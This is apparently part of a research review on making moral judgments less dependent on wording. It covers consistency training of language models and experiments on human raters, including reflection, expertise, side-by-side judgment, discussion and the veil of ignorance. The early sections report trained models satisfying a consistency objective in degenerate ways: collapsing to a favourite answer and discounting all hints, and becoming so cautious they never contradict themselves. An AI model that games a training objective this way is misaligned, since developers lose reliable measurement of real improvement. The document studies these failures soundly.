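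The most direct test used questions that a model got wrong without help and added a hint that named either the correct option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of the questions. Training made them follow both kinds far less, and by nearly the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. So the trained models still used correct hints sometimes, but they had learned to give hints less weight in general rather than to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

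It is debatable how bad this is. The hint is only the user's assertion, and it named a wrong option about 80% of the time in training, so a model had good reason to distrust it. A hint is also different from a fact about the case, so the experiment doesn't show that consistency training makes models overlook relevant facts, such as a hospital in the path of a flood. Testing that would require a relevance control.

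Still, the failure was hard to repair. In one attempt, Gupta and colleagues used the answer key to choose the training targets. They kept the model's clean answer when it was right, replaced a wrong answer with the correct one when the hint was correct, and dropped the remaining examples. The model then kept more of its response to good hints but resisted bad ones less. They point to more promising work by Wang and colleagues, who made hints correct half the time and used reinforcement learning to reward right answers, which also requires an answer key.

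Their other tests bear on whether training removes an influence or only turns it down:

- **Position.** Every training hint came before the question. At that position the training usually worked well, but when the hint came at the very end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the hint-following. Training with hints at several positions made the method that matches answers effective at the end too, though on Llama it halved the benefit at the front.
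- **Internal route.** A few components of each model carry hints to the answer. Resetting them to the values they have without a hint corrected between 60% and 91% of the hint-induced errors that remained after training, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen components. The route was therefore still in use, at least where the training had failed.
- **Favourite answers.** After rate matching, Gemma chose option D on 54% of questions without any hint. A model that prefers D automatically resists hints that name A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for this, rate matching lost its advantage over matching answers for hints placed after the options.

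The last result is a milder version of the collapse to "Yes", and a test that measures only flips could easily miss it. A moral equivalent would be a model that drifts towards answering "it depends" in every dilemma, which would make its answers consistent across framings because it no longer gave verdicts.

Some of the benefit may come from ordinary further training rather than the consistency objective. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on the same answers but left the hints out of the prompts, its tendency to follow wrong hints fell about half as much as it did with bias-augmented training. On Llama, the same control increased hint-following. Any test on moral judgments needs a control of this kind to separate the effect of the paired framings from that of further training.

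### The case for optimising self-consistency

Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. An answer that approves of opening the floodgate can look perfectly sensible, and so can one that opposes it. The fault shows only when somebody puts the two side by side. For this reason Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise the relations between a model's answers directly. They propose maximising the average of a score

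φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

over pairs of related prompts x₁ and x₂ and the answers y₁ and y₂ that the model gives. The score is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. A developer can add it to an ordinary training objective, with a weight that sets how much consistency counts.

The best practical argument for this kind of fine-tuning is that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than saying which is right. Someone who doesn't know whether the council should open the gate can still see that a model shouldn't approve when told how many homes would stay dry and object when told how many would flood. This advantage should matter most for moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. The method also works with behaviour the model already shows, so nobody has to write example answers.

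The score can also express relations other than sameness, which polarity pairs need. Requiring opposite answers to "should" and "should not" would train out the view that an act is optional. Penalising a model only when it accepts both avoids this, but a model that answers no to everything is never penalised. Requiring opposite answers to contradictory statements, such as "she is morally required to donate a kidney" and "it is permissible for her not to donate", solves both problems. A model can still treat the donation as optional, and one that always answers no fails on every pair.

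A less obvious difficulty is that comparing single answers penalises indecision. Suppose a model approves of opening the gate in half of its answers under both framings. The framing has no effect, but two independent answers still disagree half the time, so the average score is −0.5. Only a model that always approves or always opposes gets the full score of 0. Maximising this score would therefore train away indecision along with the framing effect. If a model approves 30% of the time under one framing and 70% under the other, its average score is −0.58. Moving to 50% under both improves the score only to −0.50, and improving it further requires favouring the same answer under both framings. Comparing approval rates, as Imran and colleagues do, avoids this.

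Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on consistency in useless ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend training for helpfulness at the same time or limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. They leave open the question of when consistency becomes harmful rigidity, and they say they are not calling for perfectly consistent models. They support their programme with examples but don't establish how well it would work on moral dilemmas. Still, they make a good case that training one answer at a time is a poor way to fix faults that appear only when answers are compared.

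### Training on cases without a clean prompt

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, self-scored training on moral material reduced order effects but made the model slightly more likely to accept users' framings. This fits the pattern Africa and Mani found, in which one fault decreases while a sycophantic one increases. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Phan and colleagues (2026) that applies consistency training to political manipulation, a subject closer to disputed values than exam questions are.

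The most neutral floodgate prompt is probably one that includes both numbers, with 600 of the 1,000 homes staying dry and 400 flooding. It is easier to defend as a reference than either one-sided version because it contains all the information in both. But it still puts one number first and describes the act in a particular way. A careful developer would therefore use several versions that include both numbers, vary their order, and take the average approval rate as the target.

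The developer could also preserve the model's response to morally relevant facts without deciding what that response should be. Suppose the original model, averaged over the complete versions, approves of opening the gate 50% of the time, but only 20% of the time when the smaller district contains a hospital. Rate matching could then train the model towards 50% approval on every framing of the first case and 20% on every framing of the second. If this worked, the wording would no longer affect the approval rate, but the hospital would still lower it by 30 percentage points. The trained model would also keep any errors in the original averages, including any bias that all the versions share.

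## Asking human raters to reflect before they answer

A developer could take the target answers for training from people instead of the model, but would first need to make those answers depend less on presentation. The cheapest option is to show each rater one version of a case, as usual, and get them to think harder before they answer. In experiments, this has sometimes changed people's verdicts but has seldom made those verdicts less dependent on the wording.

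### How thinking harder is supposed to help

Five procedures are common, and each relies on a different mechanism:

- A forced delay stops the rater from answering for, say, 15 seconds. It should help if framing works through a quick first reaction that people would correct given time.
- A warning tells the rater that the wording could sway them. To correct for this, they have to know which way it pushed them and how far.
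- A request for reasons makes the rater look for considerations that another person would accept, including some that the text didn't stress.
- A prompt to imagine other descriptions asks the rater to supply the missing version, for example that if 600 of 1,000 homes stay dry, 400 flood.
- Selecting experts relies on thinking done before the task. Someone who has worked on similar cases for years may have a settled answer that the wording can't easily shift.

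Whether the first four can work depends on what causes framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, describe two views. One is that the effects come from shallow thinking, so anyone who thought for longer would notice other ways to describe the problem. The other is that they resemble visual illusions, which persist however hard people look. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that people automatically convert the words of a sentence into its meaning, but often don't convert a description of their options into a neutral form. A rater who never makes that conversion will spend the extra time thinking about the problem as it was worded, in terms of dry homes.

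### A test on professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested experts and combined several of the other procedures in one condition. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% had PhDs) and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects by emailing members of US university departments. The philosophers included 104 professors specialising in ethics.

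A random half of the participants received instructions to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". After reading each case, they had to wait at least 15 seconds before the question appeared. The instructions slowed people down, with a median time of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 in the control group.

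Everyone read two trolley cases in random order. One was Switch, the side-track case with a boxcar in place of the trolley. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad):

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
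|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Changing the order of the scenarios shifted ratings of Switch by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. As a result, 24% of people rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference in order effects between philosophers and other academics, or between people who had reflected and people who hadn't.

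Participants then chose between programmes in two disaster problems modelled on the disease problem, one phrased in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% did when the options mentioned lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 points is nearly as large as the gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, and it implies that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. Reflection had no significant effect on the gap.

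A null result like this is informative only if the study was large enough to detect a real improvement, and this one probably was. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had 1,378 answers to the first disaster problem. If reflection had halved the framing effect, they would have detected the change more than 95% of the time, but they would probably have missed a reduction of a fifth.

The evidence about special knowledge is weaker. Among the philosophers, 62% said they were already familiar with framing effects, 26% said they had held a stable opinion about the issues before the study, and 13% considered themselves experts on the issues. None of these groups showed significantly smaller framing effects. But only about 65 people considered themselves experts, so if their expertise had halved the effect, the study would have had roughly a 40% chance of detecting it.

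The trolley results also give no sign that specializing in ethics reduces order effects. Ethics professors rated the two cases the same 26% of the time when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% for the other philosophers. The ethics professors' larger order effect could be due to chance, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution because they compared many subgroups.

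Familiarity with framing effects is also a rough substitute for a warning, since a philosopher who knows the disease problem has good reason to be wary of a near copy of it. An explicit warning just before the question might work better because it would remind raters to use what they know. But it seems unlikely to help much, given the results for the jurors who were told to disregard evidence.

Experts' susceptibility may mean that they were responding to a real difference, such as the "at least" readings that Mandel described. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably know the numbers are exact. They add that if the difference were real, the same wording should have had the same effect in both problems, but answers to the second problem were closer to an even split. This second reply is less convincing, because the first problem used the opposite wording and may have changed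 how people read the second.

### Whether these were the right experts

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objects to an earlier round of such experiments, including one that Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2012. She argues that famous cases make the comparison unfair because they give philosophers and newcomers different tasks. A philosopher who has taught the trolley cases for years could recall her usual verdict, whereas a newcomer has to form one. A remembered verdict shouldn't depend on which case came first, so the philosophers who showed order effects may be those who had never settled on a verdict.

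Rini also distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Philosophers might have better intuitions than other people, or they might make better use of equally unreliable ones. She draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theories to rest on "considered judgments", which a person holds with confidence and keeps over time. A philosopher whose first reactions are as easily swayed as anyone's could still be good at recognising which to discard.

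*On intuitional stability* (Wright, 2010) reports two studies in which people's judgments about cases were often stable and people had some awareness of which ones were. If raters have this awareness, a researcher could ask them how settled each judgment is and keep only the settled ones.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman added their questions about stable opinions partly to address this objection. Philosophers who claimed stable opinions were no less affected by order or framing, which suggests that such claims are a poor guide to actual stability. But the questions came after the cases and concerned the topic as a whole, not each verdict. Professionals may also be reluctant to admit to unstable opinions on their own subject. It would be more informative to ask for confidence in each answer, then check whether the confident answers depend less on the wording.

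In *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, Buckwalter replies that Rini gives no evidence for her empirical premises. A retest could help settle whether philosophers recall old verdicts or form new ones. If philosophers who have taught the trolley cases give different answers several months apart, with the order unchanged, most of them can't be reporting a fixed answer from memory.

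In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), Horne and Livengood argue that any plausible version of the inference from order effects to unreliability leads to an untenable conclusion. Part of their case is that an earlier scenario can teach people something. This explanation fits newcomers better than philosophers, who are unlikely to learn much from rereading a familiar trolley case.

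Much of this dispute matters less for a rating task than for philosophy. A rater usually judges one case and moves on, without a chance to compare that judgment with others or discard it. The task needs better intuitions, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection produces them.

If experts do have an advantage in using their intuitions, it might make more sense to ask them for general principles, but the evidence on this is mixed. After presenting the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 59% said it was worse, compared with 62% of those who had read it second, so the order made little difference. But in the 2012 study, the order had changed philosophers' endorsement of the same principle. In the 2015 study, the cases also affected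 philosophers' answers about a different principle. After reading Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% after reading Push.

### Where experts did better

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) describes a broader comparison of moral philosophers with laypeople, using five framings, each applied to a different scenario. In one, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how much they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The other framings included a version of the disease problem and the addition of an irrelevant option.

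Across the five scenarios taken together, framing affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. Only the disease problem had a clearly significant effect on philosophers, while both it and the shark scenario affected laypeople. According to an extract from the paper published by Ethical Psychology (2021), philosophers were less biased than laypeople on these two scenarios, with no significant difference on the other three.

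When Schwitzgebel asked about the number of comparisons, Wiegmann replied that the advantage on the disease problem would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but the advantage on the shark scenario would not. He still expected the shark result to replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage on the disease problem.

Different comparison groups may explain the conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other highly educated academics, whereas Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. Education in general, or a habit of taking tests carefully, could have produced the philosophers' advantage in Horvath and Wiegmann's study. The measures also differed, since one study asked people to choose a programme and the other asked how far they agreed with a claim.

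Horvath and Wiegmann call the result "cold comfort" for defenders of expertise, because nobody can predict without experiments where experts will do better. Greater skill with concepts doesn't seem to protect against bias either. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022) describes experiments that found some evidence that philosophers and laypeople differ in conceptual competence, but no difference in their susceptibility to the most relevant bias.

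### People who like to think

Some people enjoy thinking more than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave this questionnaire to 365 Princeton students, who also answered up to seven framing problems. Each student saw one version of each problem, and half the students had to explain every choice.

Neither a high need for cognition nor giving reasons made students less susceptible to framing. In the disease problem, 28% of students took the gamble in the lives-saved version and 68% in the deaths version. Over the seven problems, LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 interactions between framing, need for cognition and giving reasons. One was significant, about as many as chance would produce. In that case, a choice between surgery and radiation, only the students who gave reasons showed a significant framing effect. Need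 for cognition was also almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how many of a student's answers followed the framing.

In a second study, 292 students saw both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. This time the keen thinkers were more consistent. Of the students with high need for cognition, 79% made the same choice both times, compared with 65% of the others. But framing had influenced both groups equally in their first answers, when 25% took the gamble in one version and 57% in the other. The keen thinkers were better at matching their second answer to their first, which is imposition, with whichever version they happened to see first as the reference framing.

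Whether people saw one version or two explains some of the disagreement in earlier research, but not all of it. In *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects* (1996), each person saw only one version, and framing had a significant effect on people with low need for cognition but not on those with high need for cognition. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the high group still leaned in the usual direction and that the sample was smaller than their own. An effect can easily be significant in one group and not in the other even when the true effects are equal. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* says that research on thinking style and framing has tended to find small effects.

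Very long reflection might reduce framing effects more. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe an experiment by Sieck and Yates in which people spent 50 minutes on a problem before choosing and giving reasons. This reduced the framing effect on the disease problem, but a gap of 18 percentage points remained. LeBoeuf and Shafir suspect that people may have partly forgotten the original wording. Few rating tasks allow 50 minutes for each case.

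### When reflection changes the verdict

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported that reflection affects moral judgment. In their first experiment, people who had just worked through arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian verdicts (those that favour the best overall outcome) on moral dilemmas. In their second, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings and an argument that it was acceptable. A strong argument persuaded them more than a weak one, but only if they had time to think.

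Neither result has held up well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study and classes both as failures. In one, doing the puzzles first did not produce stronger utilitarian responses. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), Herec and colleagues tested the sibling scenario on Czech students, giving them either no extra time or two minutes. Among 347 students, neither time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. Among 717 others, the strong argument had a very small advantage, but extra time didn't increase it.

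Other kinds of reflection may still change verdicts. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms without changing their sensitivity to consequences. People who reflected under Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions judged Push and Drop more harshly than the control group did, and 39% of them gave their two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the control group.

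Reflection can change raters' judgments without making them less dependent on framing. Suppose 70% of raters approve of opening the floodgate when they read about dry homes and 30% when they read about flooded ones. After reflection, the figures are 60% and 20%. Approval has fallen by 10 points under both wordings, but the gap between them is still 40 points. A researcher who tested only one wording would see the 10-point change and could mistake it for the removal of a bias. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley results, reflection similarly shifted the ratings but did not detectably reduce the influence of order.

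### What to expect in a rating task

A short delay is likely to lengthen a rating task and leave most of the framing effect in place. A general warning is easy to include, but there is little reason to rely on it. Asking raters for reasons is more useful for detecting framing effects than for correcting them. If raters who read about dry homes never mention the flooded ones, their explanations show what the text led them to overlook.

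Researchers can show raters the other description instead of asking them to imagine it, since raters tend not to reword the case themselves. When the raters are experts, it makes sense to run a pilot on the actual cases, because experts' advantage over non-experts seems to vary with the framing and may not exist.

Testing any of these procedures takes far more people than demonstrating the original effect. The researcher needs four groups, so that each of the two wordings appears both with the procedure and without it. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of people in each group is approximately:

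n = 7.85 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / (difference between the two gaps)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's non-philosopher group, 83% and 43% took the gamble, a gap of 40 points. If a procedure halved this gap around the same midpoint, the rates would be 73% and 53%. The four values of p(1 − p) add to 0.832 and the gaps differ by 0.20, so n is 7.85 × 0.832 / 0.04, which rounds up to 164 people in each of the four groups, or 656 in all. Detecting the original framing effect would take only 38 people.

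Smaller effects are much harder to study:

| Rates without the procedure | Rates if it halves the effect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% and 43% (disaster problems) | 73% and 53% | 164 | 656 |
| 94% and 78% (diverting the trolley) | 90% and 82% | about 570 | about 2,280 |
| 55% and 45% (a weak framing) | 52.5% and 47.5% | 3,120 | 12,480 |

With only 50 people per group, a procedure that halved the 40-point gap would produce a significant result about a third of the time. The lack of a significant improvement in a small pilot is therefore weak evidence that the procedure doesn't work.

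Having each rater judge several cases, with the wording of each chosen at random, reduces the cost. But as with prompts that share errors, ten answers from one rater provide less information than ten from different people. The cases also need to be dissimilar, because in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, a single disaster problem with the opposite wording shifted people's answers to the next one.

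## Showing human raters both versions and asking them to reconcile them

A researcher can show raters another description of a case instead of asking them to imagine one. A rater who approved of opening the floodgate when she read about 600 dry homes, but objected when she read about 400 flooded ones, can then decide which answer she stands by. This tends to make people more consistent. But a rater can also become consistent by fitting her second answer to her first, and a researcher who only checks whether the two answers match can't tell whether she did.

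### Five procedures

- Judging in sequence: the rater answers under one wording, does other tasks for a while, then answers under the other wording.
- Judging side by side: the rater reads both wordings, or two related cases, on one page before answering anything.
- Pointing out a conflict: software finds two answers that disagree, shows them together and asks whether anything about the case justifies the difference. The rater can change either answer, both or neither.
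- Discussion: half of a small group reads one wording and half reads the other. They talk, then each person answers in private.
- A veil of ignorance: the rater imagines having an equal chance of being each person affected, says what she would want for her own sake, and then judges the original case.

### Consistent answers that depend on the first one

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers a Push case and a Switch case in varying order. They later asked them about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect of saving others can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. People often use the doctrine to explain why diverting the trolley (Switch) is better than pushing the man (Push).

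| Case the philosophers read first | Rated the two cases alike | Then endorsed the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 73% | 46% |
| Switch | 54% | 62% |

Philosophers who saw Push first mostly treated the two cases alike, while those who saw Switch first more often distinguished them and more often endorsed a principle that separates them. Some philosophers seem to have picked a principle to suit verdicts that the order had already influenced. However, the percentages don't show whether order affected the same individuals' answers to both questions, and in the 2015 study it made little difference to endorsement of this principle. The result is therefore better evidence that experts can fit a principle to order-influenced verdicts than that they usually do so.

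Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) called a similar pattern in people's valuations "coherent arbitrariness". They asked business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay it for each of several goods, and then name the most they would pay. Students with the highest fifth of numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. Each student's bids made sense relative to one another, while an irrelevant number had influenced how high they all were. (Maniadis, Tufano and List later repeated another experiment from the same article and found a weaker effect.)

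The same could happen with the floodgate. Suppose raters who first read the wording about dry homes accept flooding up to 500 homes to save 600, while raters who first read the wording about flooded homes accept flooding only up to 300. Every rater approves less as the number of flooded homes rises, and every rater gives matching answers to the two wordings. They would therefore pass both a consistency test and a relevance control that varied the number of homes. The researcher can detect the effect only by comparing raters who started with different wordings.

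### Judging cases side by side

People often answer differently when they can compare options. For example, one job might pay $75,000 to you and to everyone with similar credentials, while another pays you $85,000 and people with similar credentials $95,000. People tend to rate the first job higher when they see one offer at a time, but choose the second when they see both.

Comparing candidates side by side seems to help in hiring. Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that evaluators were more likely to focus on individual performance when they assessed candidates together, and on group stereotypes when they assessed them separately. Hiring has an outside standard that moral dilemmas lack, because a candidate's later performance can prove an evaluator wrong.

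Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You’re Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, tested comparison on two trolley cases. In Drop, a switch opens a trap door and drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, which saves five workers. In Divert, a switch sends the boxcar down a side track, which kills one worker and saves three. Of 300 people recruited online, about a third read Drop, a third read Divert, and a third read that both were happening at once and they had time to use only one switch. They then said what they would do:

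| What people read | Drop the man | Divert the boxcar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop alone | 41.0% | not offered | 59.0% |
| Divert alone | not offered | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| Both together | 44.7% | 18.1% | 37.2% |

Much of the 57-point fall in support for diverting could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because someone who accepts both acts can choose the one that saves more lives. But in the separate groups, 75.5% accepted diverting and 41.0% accepted dropping, so at least 34.5% of people would accept diverting and reject dropping. If they had kept those views, they would have diverted when they saw both cases. Only 18.1% did, so at least 16% of people gave up the distinction, assuming the groups were alike. A second experiment asked 201 people what they would do and 309 what they should do, and the same subtraction gives minimums of 23% and 16%.

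People resolved the conflict in opposite directions. Dropping the man was the most popular of the three choices, but doing nothing also became more popular than it had been in Divert alone. Barak-Corren and colleagues asked the people who chose to do nothing what their second choice would be, and 19 of 30 in the "would" version and 18 of 32 in the "should" version chose to drop the man. In a third experiment, with 330 people, diverting was rated more moral than dropping among those who saw only one case (6.0 against 5.0 out of 10). Those who compared the two rated dropping slightly more moral, by 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

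Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who compare cases look for a principle they can put into words. The doctrine of double effect, which would favour diverting, is harder to state than "save the most lives" or "do no harm", and in earlier research most people couldn't explain why they judged such cases differently. Side-by-side judgment may therefore favour principles that are easy to state. If the doctrine of double effect is right, comparing the cases made people's judgments less accurate, even though it made them more principled.

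Comparison also makes people less sensitive to some other differences. In the experiments in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, harming someone through an intermediary affected judgments under conditions that favoured intuition, but not under conditions that favoured reflection. Someone who thinks responsibility really is weaker when another person does the harm would not call this loss of sensitivity an improvement.

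These experiments compare different acts, so they don't directly test whether comparison removes an effect of wording. A rater who sees both floodgate texts can see that they describe the same homes, so she has less reason to defend two different verdicts. But even if she recognises that the verdicts should match, she still has to decide which one to keep.

### Pointing out a conflict

Telling raters that their answers conflict suggests that the researcher wants the answers to match, and some raters may not want to make them match. In the 1993 experiments on the disease problem, 31% and 53% of the people who had shown the framing effect did not say that both versions should be treated alike. The instructions should therefore make it as easy to keep both answers as to change one.

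A relevance control can show whether raters are thinking about the conflict or only complying. For this control, the researcher also sends the message to raters who approved of opening the gate in the plain case but objected when the smaller district contained a hospital. Suppose raters reconcile 80 of 100 conflicts between wordings. If they reconcile only 15 of 100 hospital conflicts, they are distinguishing changes in wording from changes in the facts. If they reconcile 70, the message is probably making them match their answers just to be consistent, and it is training them to ignore the hospital.

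It also helps to record which answer each rater changed. If 70 of the 80 raters who reconciled the wordings changed their second answer to match their first, the procedure mostly preserved first answers. If 70 switched to the answer they had given for dry homes, whichever wording they read first, the dry-homes wording has become the reference framing.

### Discussion between people who read different versions

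Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, used the disease problem and similar problems to test two ways of exposing people to a competing frame. Some people read one version and then the opposite one. Others discussed the problem in small groups whose members had read either the same version or different ones. A comparison group read a single version alone. Reading both versions or discussing the problem in a mixed group limited framing effects and often eliminated them. The effects persisted more in groups whose members had all read the same version, probably because nobody there was likely to bring up the other one.

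This result is more encouraging than those for delays and expertise. Comparing people who started with opposite versions is the right test, because if they end up with the same distribution of answers, they can't all have kept the answer their first version produced.

In discussion groups, however, the comparison can miss an effect of presentation. Suppose each group of four contains two readers of each floodgate text, and everyone adopts the view of whoever speaks first. Readers of both texts then give the same answer within every group, so the difference between the two kinds of reader is zero, even though each group's verdict depends on which text the first speaker read.

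To detect this, a researcher can randomly choose who speaks first, or vary the mix so that some groups have three readers of the dry-homes text and others have three readers of the flooded-homes text. If the mostly dry-homes groups approve 60% of the time and the mostly flooded-homes groups 45%, the wording still affects the answers. The researcher also has to count groups rather than people, because 100 groups of four provide only 100 independent answers if every group ends up unanimous.

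### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls, who wanted moral theories to rest on considered judgments, proposed that people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that people who don't know how a rule will affect them can't choose it to suit themselves, which is why many people regard the result as fair.

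Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this idea into an exercise. In the footbridge case, participants imagined an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, which gave them a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if someone pushed the man and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. They said what they would want for their own sake, then judged the ordinary case. A control group judged only the ordinary case. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 people, Huang and colleagues found that the exercise led to choices that favoured the greater good. The experiments also covered a medical dilemma, a real donation and a policy for self-driving cars.

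One of the experiments, with 735 people, tested whether the arithmetic alone could explain the effect. A self-driving car could hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and the comparison group imagined a 9 in 10 chance. Both groups had to calculate odds and take other people's perspectives, but the veil group later approved more of swerving. By itself, this result could also come from people sticking to their first answer, since the two sets of odds invite opposite first answers. Huang and colleagues conclude from further controls that this anchoring can't explain the effect.

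Members of the same team later used the exercise on a choice between two patients who needed a hospital's last ventilator. One was 65 and had arrived first, the other was 25, and either would live to 80 if saved. Among 1,256 people who passed the comprehension checks, 53% of the control group and 61% of the veil group said it was acceptable to save the younger patient. Among people aged 60 or over, the figures were 33% and 62%, and the control group's difference between age groups was no longer detectable in the veil group. Only 110 participants were that old, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the exercise seems to have reduced the influence of self-interest, as intended. Some people also didn't repeat their first answer when judging acceptability. Behind the veil, 77% wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, so at least 16% of the group must have wanted this for themselves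 without going on to call it acceptable.

The veil can reduce self-interest without removing framing. It hides who the rater is, but the wording of the case can still influence her. A researcher could bring back the original framing by telling her either that opening the gate gives her a 60% chance of a dry home or that it gives her a 40% chance of a flooded one. Testing whether the veil protects against framing would require the same four-group design as testing reflection.

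The exercise also appears to build in a moral view. If people have equal chances of being anyone and care only about surviving, they will want whatever saves the most lives. The economist John Harsanyi used this argument to defend utilitarianism. Rawls rejected the equal odds and thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. In the footbridge case somebody dies whatever happens, so a rule that considers only the worst outcome favours neither option, and the utilitarian answer depends on assuming equal odds. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that philosophers disagree similarly about how people behind a veil would share out medical care.

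The exercise's designers draw a moral conclusion from it. *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017) presents its results as "contrary to the Rawlsian account", and *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman) argues that the findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. An opponent can reply that the exercise asks only about chances of survival, so it draws attention away from whether someone uses the man's body as a means and doesn't help people weigh that consideration fairly.

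Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a judgment most people favour behind the veil of ignorance can count as evidence in ethics, assuming the veil is effective and robust. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that it is robust. The study tested one veil based on Rawls and another based on Harsanyi, using dilemmas about self-driving cars. Veil reasoning affected people's judgments, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they learned the facts, so the veil may itself be subject to a presentation effect.

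### The philosophical case for revision

Many philosophers regard changing one answer to fit another as the normal method of ethics, although so far it has looked like a way to hide a bias. Rawls called its goal reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. Where the two conflict, she revises either the principle or the judgment, and continues until they fit together. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* describes the result as coherence between theory and intuitions, and argues that moral principles have no inherent truth apart from their consistency with considered judgments.

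On this view, a rater who revises her second answer has done nothing wrong. She may have realised that she had no good reason to treat the two descriptions differently. She is equally free to revise her first answer instead.

One objection to this method is that a rater's conclusions could depend on which case she reads first. Suppose she reads the switch case and approves of diverting the trolley. She then reads the footbridge case, finds pushing the man unacceptable, and adopts the doctrine of double effect to explain the difference. If she had read the footbridge case first, she might have concluded that nobody may kill one person to save five, and rejected diverting the trolley too. Both sets of views are coherent, and she could sincerely defend either. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* adds that moral intuitions carry cognitive biases, so making them coherent doesn't necessarily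 remove the biases.

Defenders can answer that proper reflective equilibrium is wide, meaning that a person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. A rater who did this would consider both routes before settling on a view. That might lead people with different starting points to agree, but the method doesn't guarantee it. A rating task also allows only minutes for a process that can take philosophers years.

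The disagreement suggests a test that compares the final answers of raters who read the two floodgate texts in opposite orders. Horne and Livengood distinguish changes that occur while people are still receiving information from order effects that remain once they have all of it. If reading both texts teaches raters something, both groups have learned the same facts by the end, and their final answers should be distributed in the same way.

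### Randomising which version comes first

The researcher randomly assigns half the raters to read about dry homes first and half to read about flooded homes first. Each rater answers after the first text, reads the second, reconciles any conflict and gives a final answer. The researcher then compares the final answers of the two groups.

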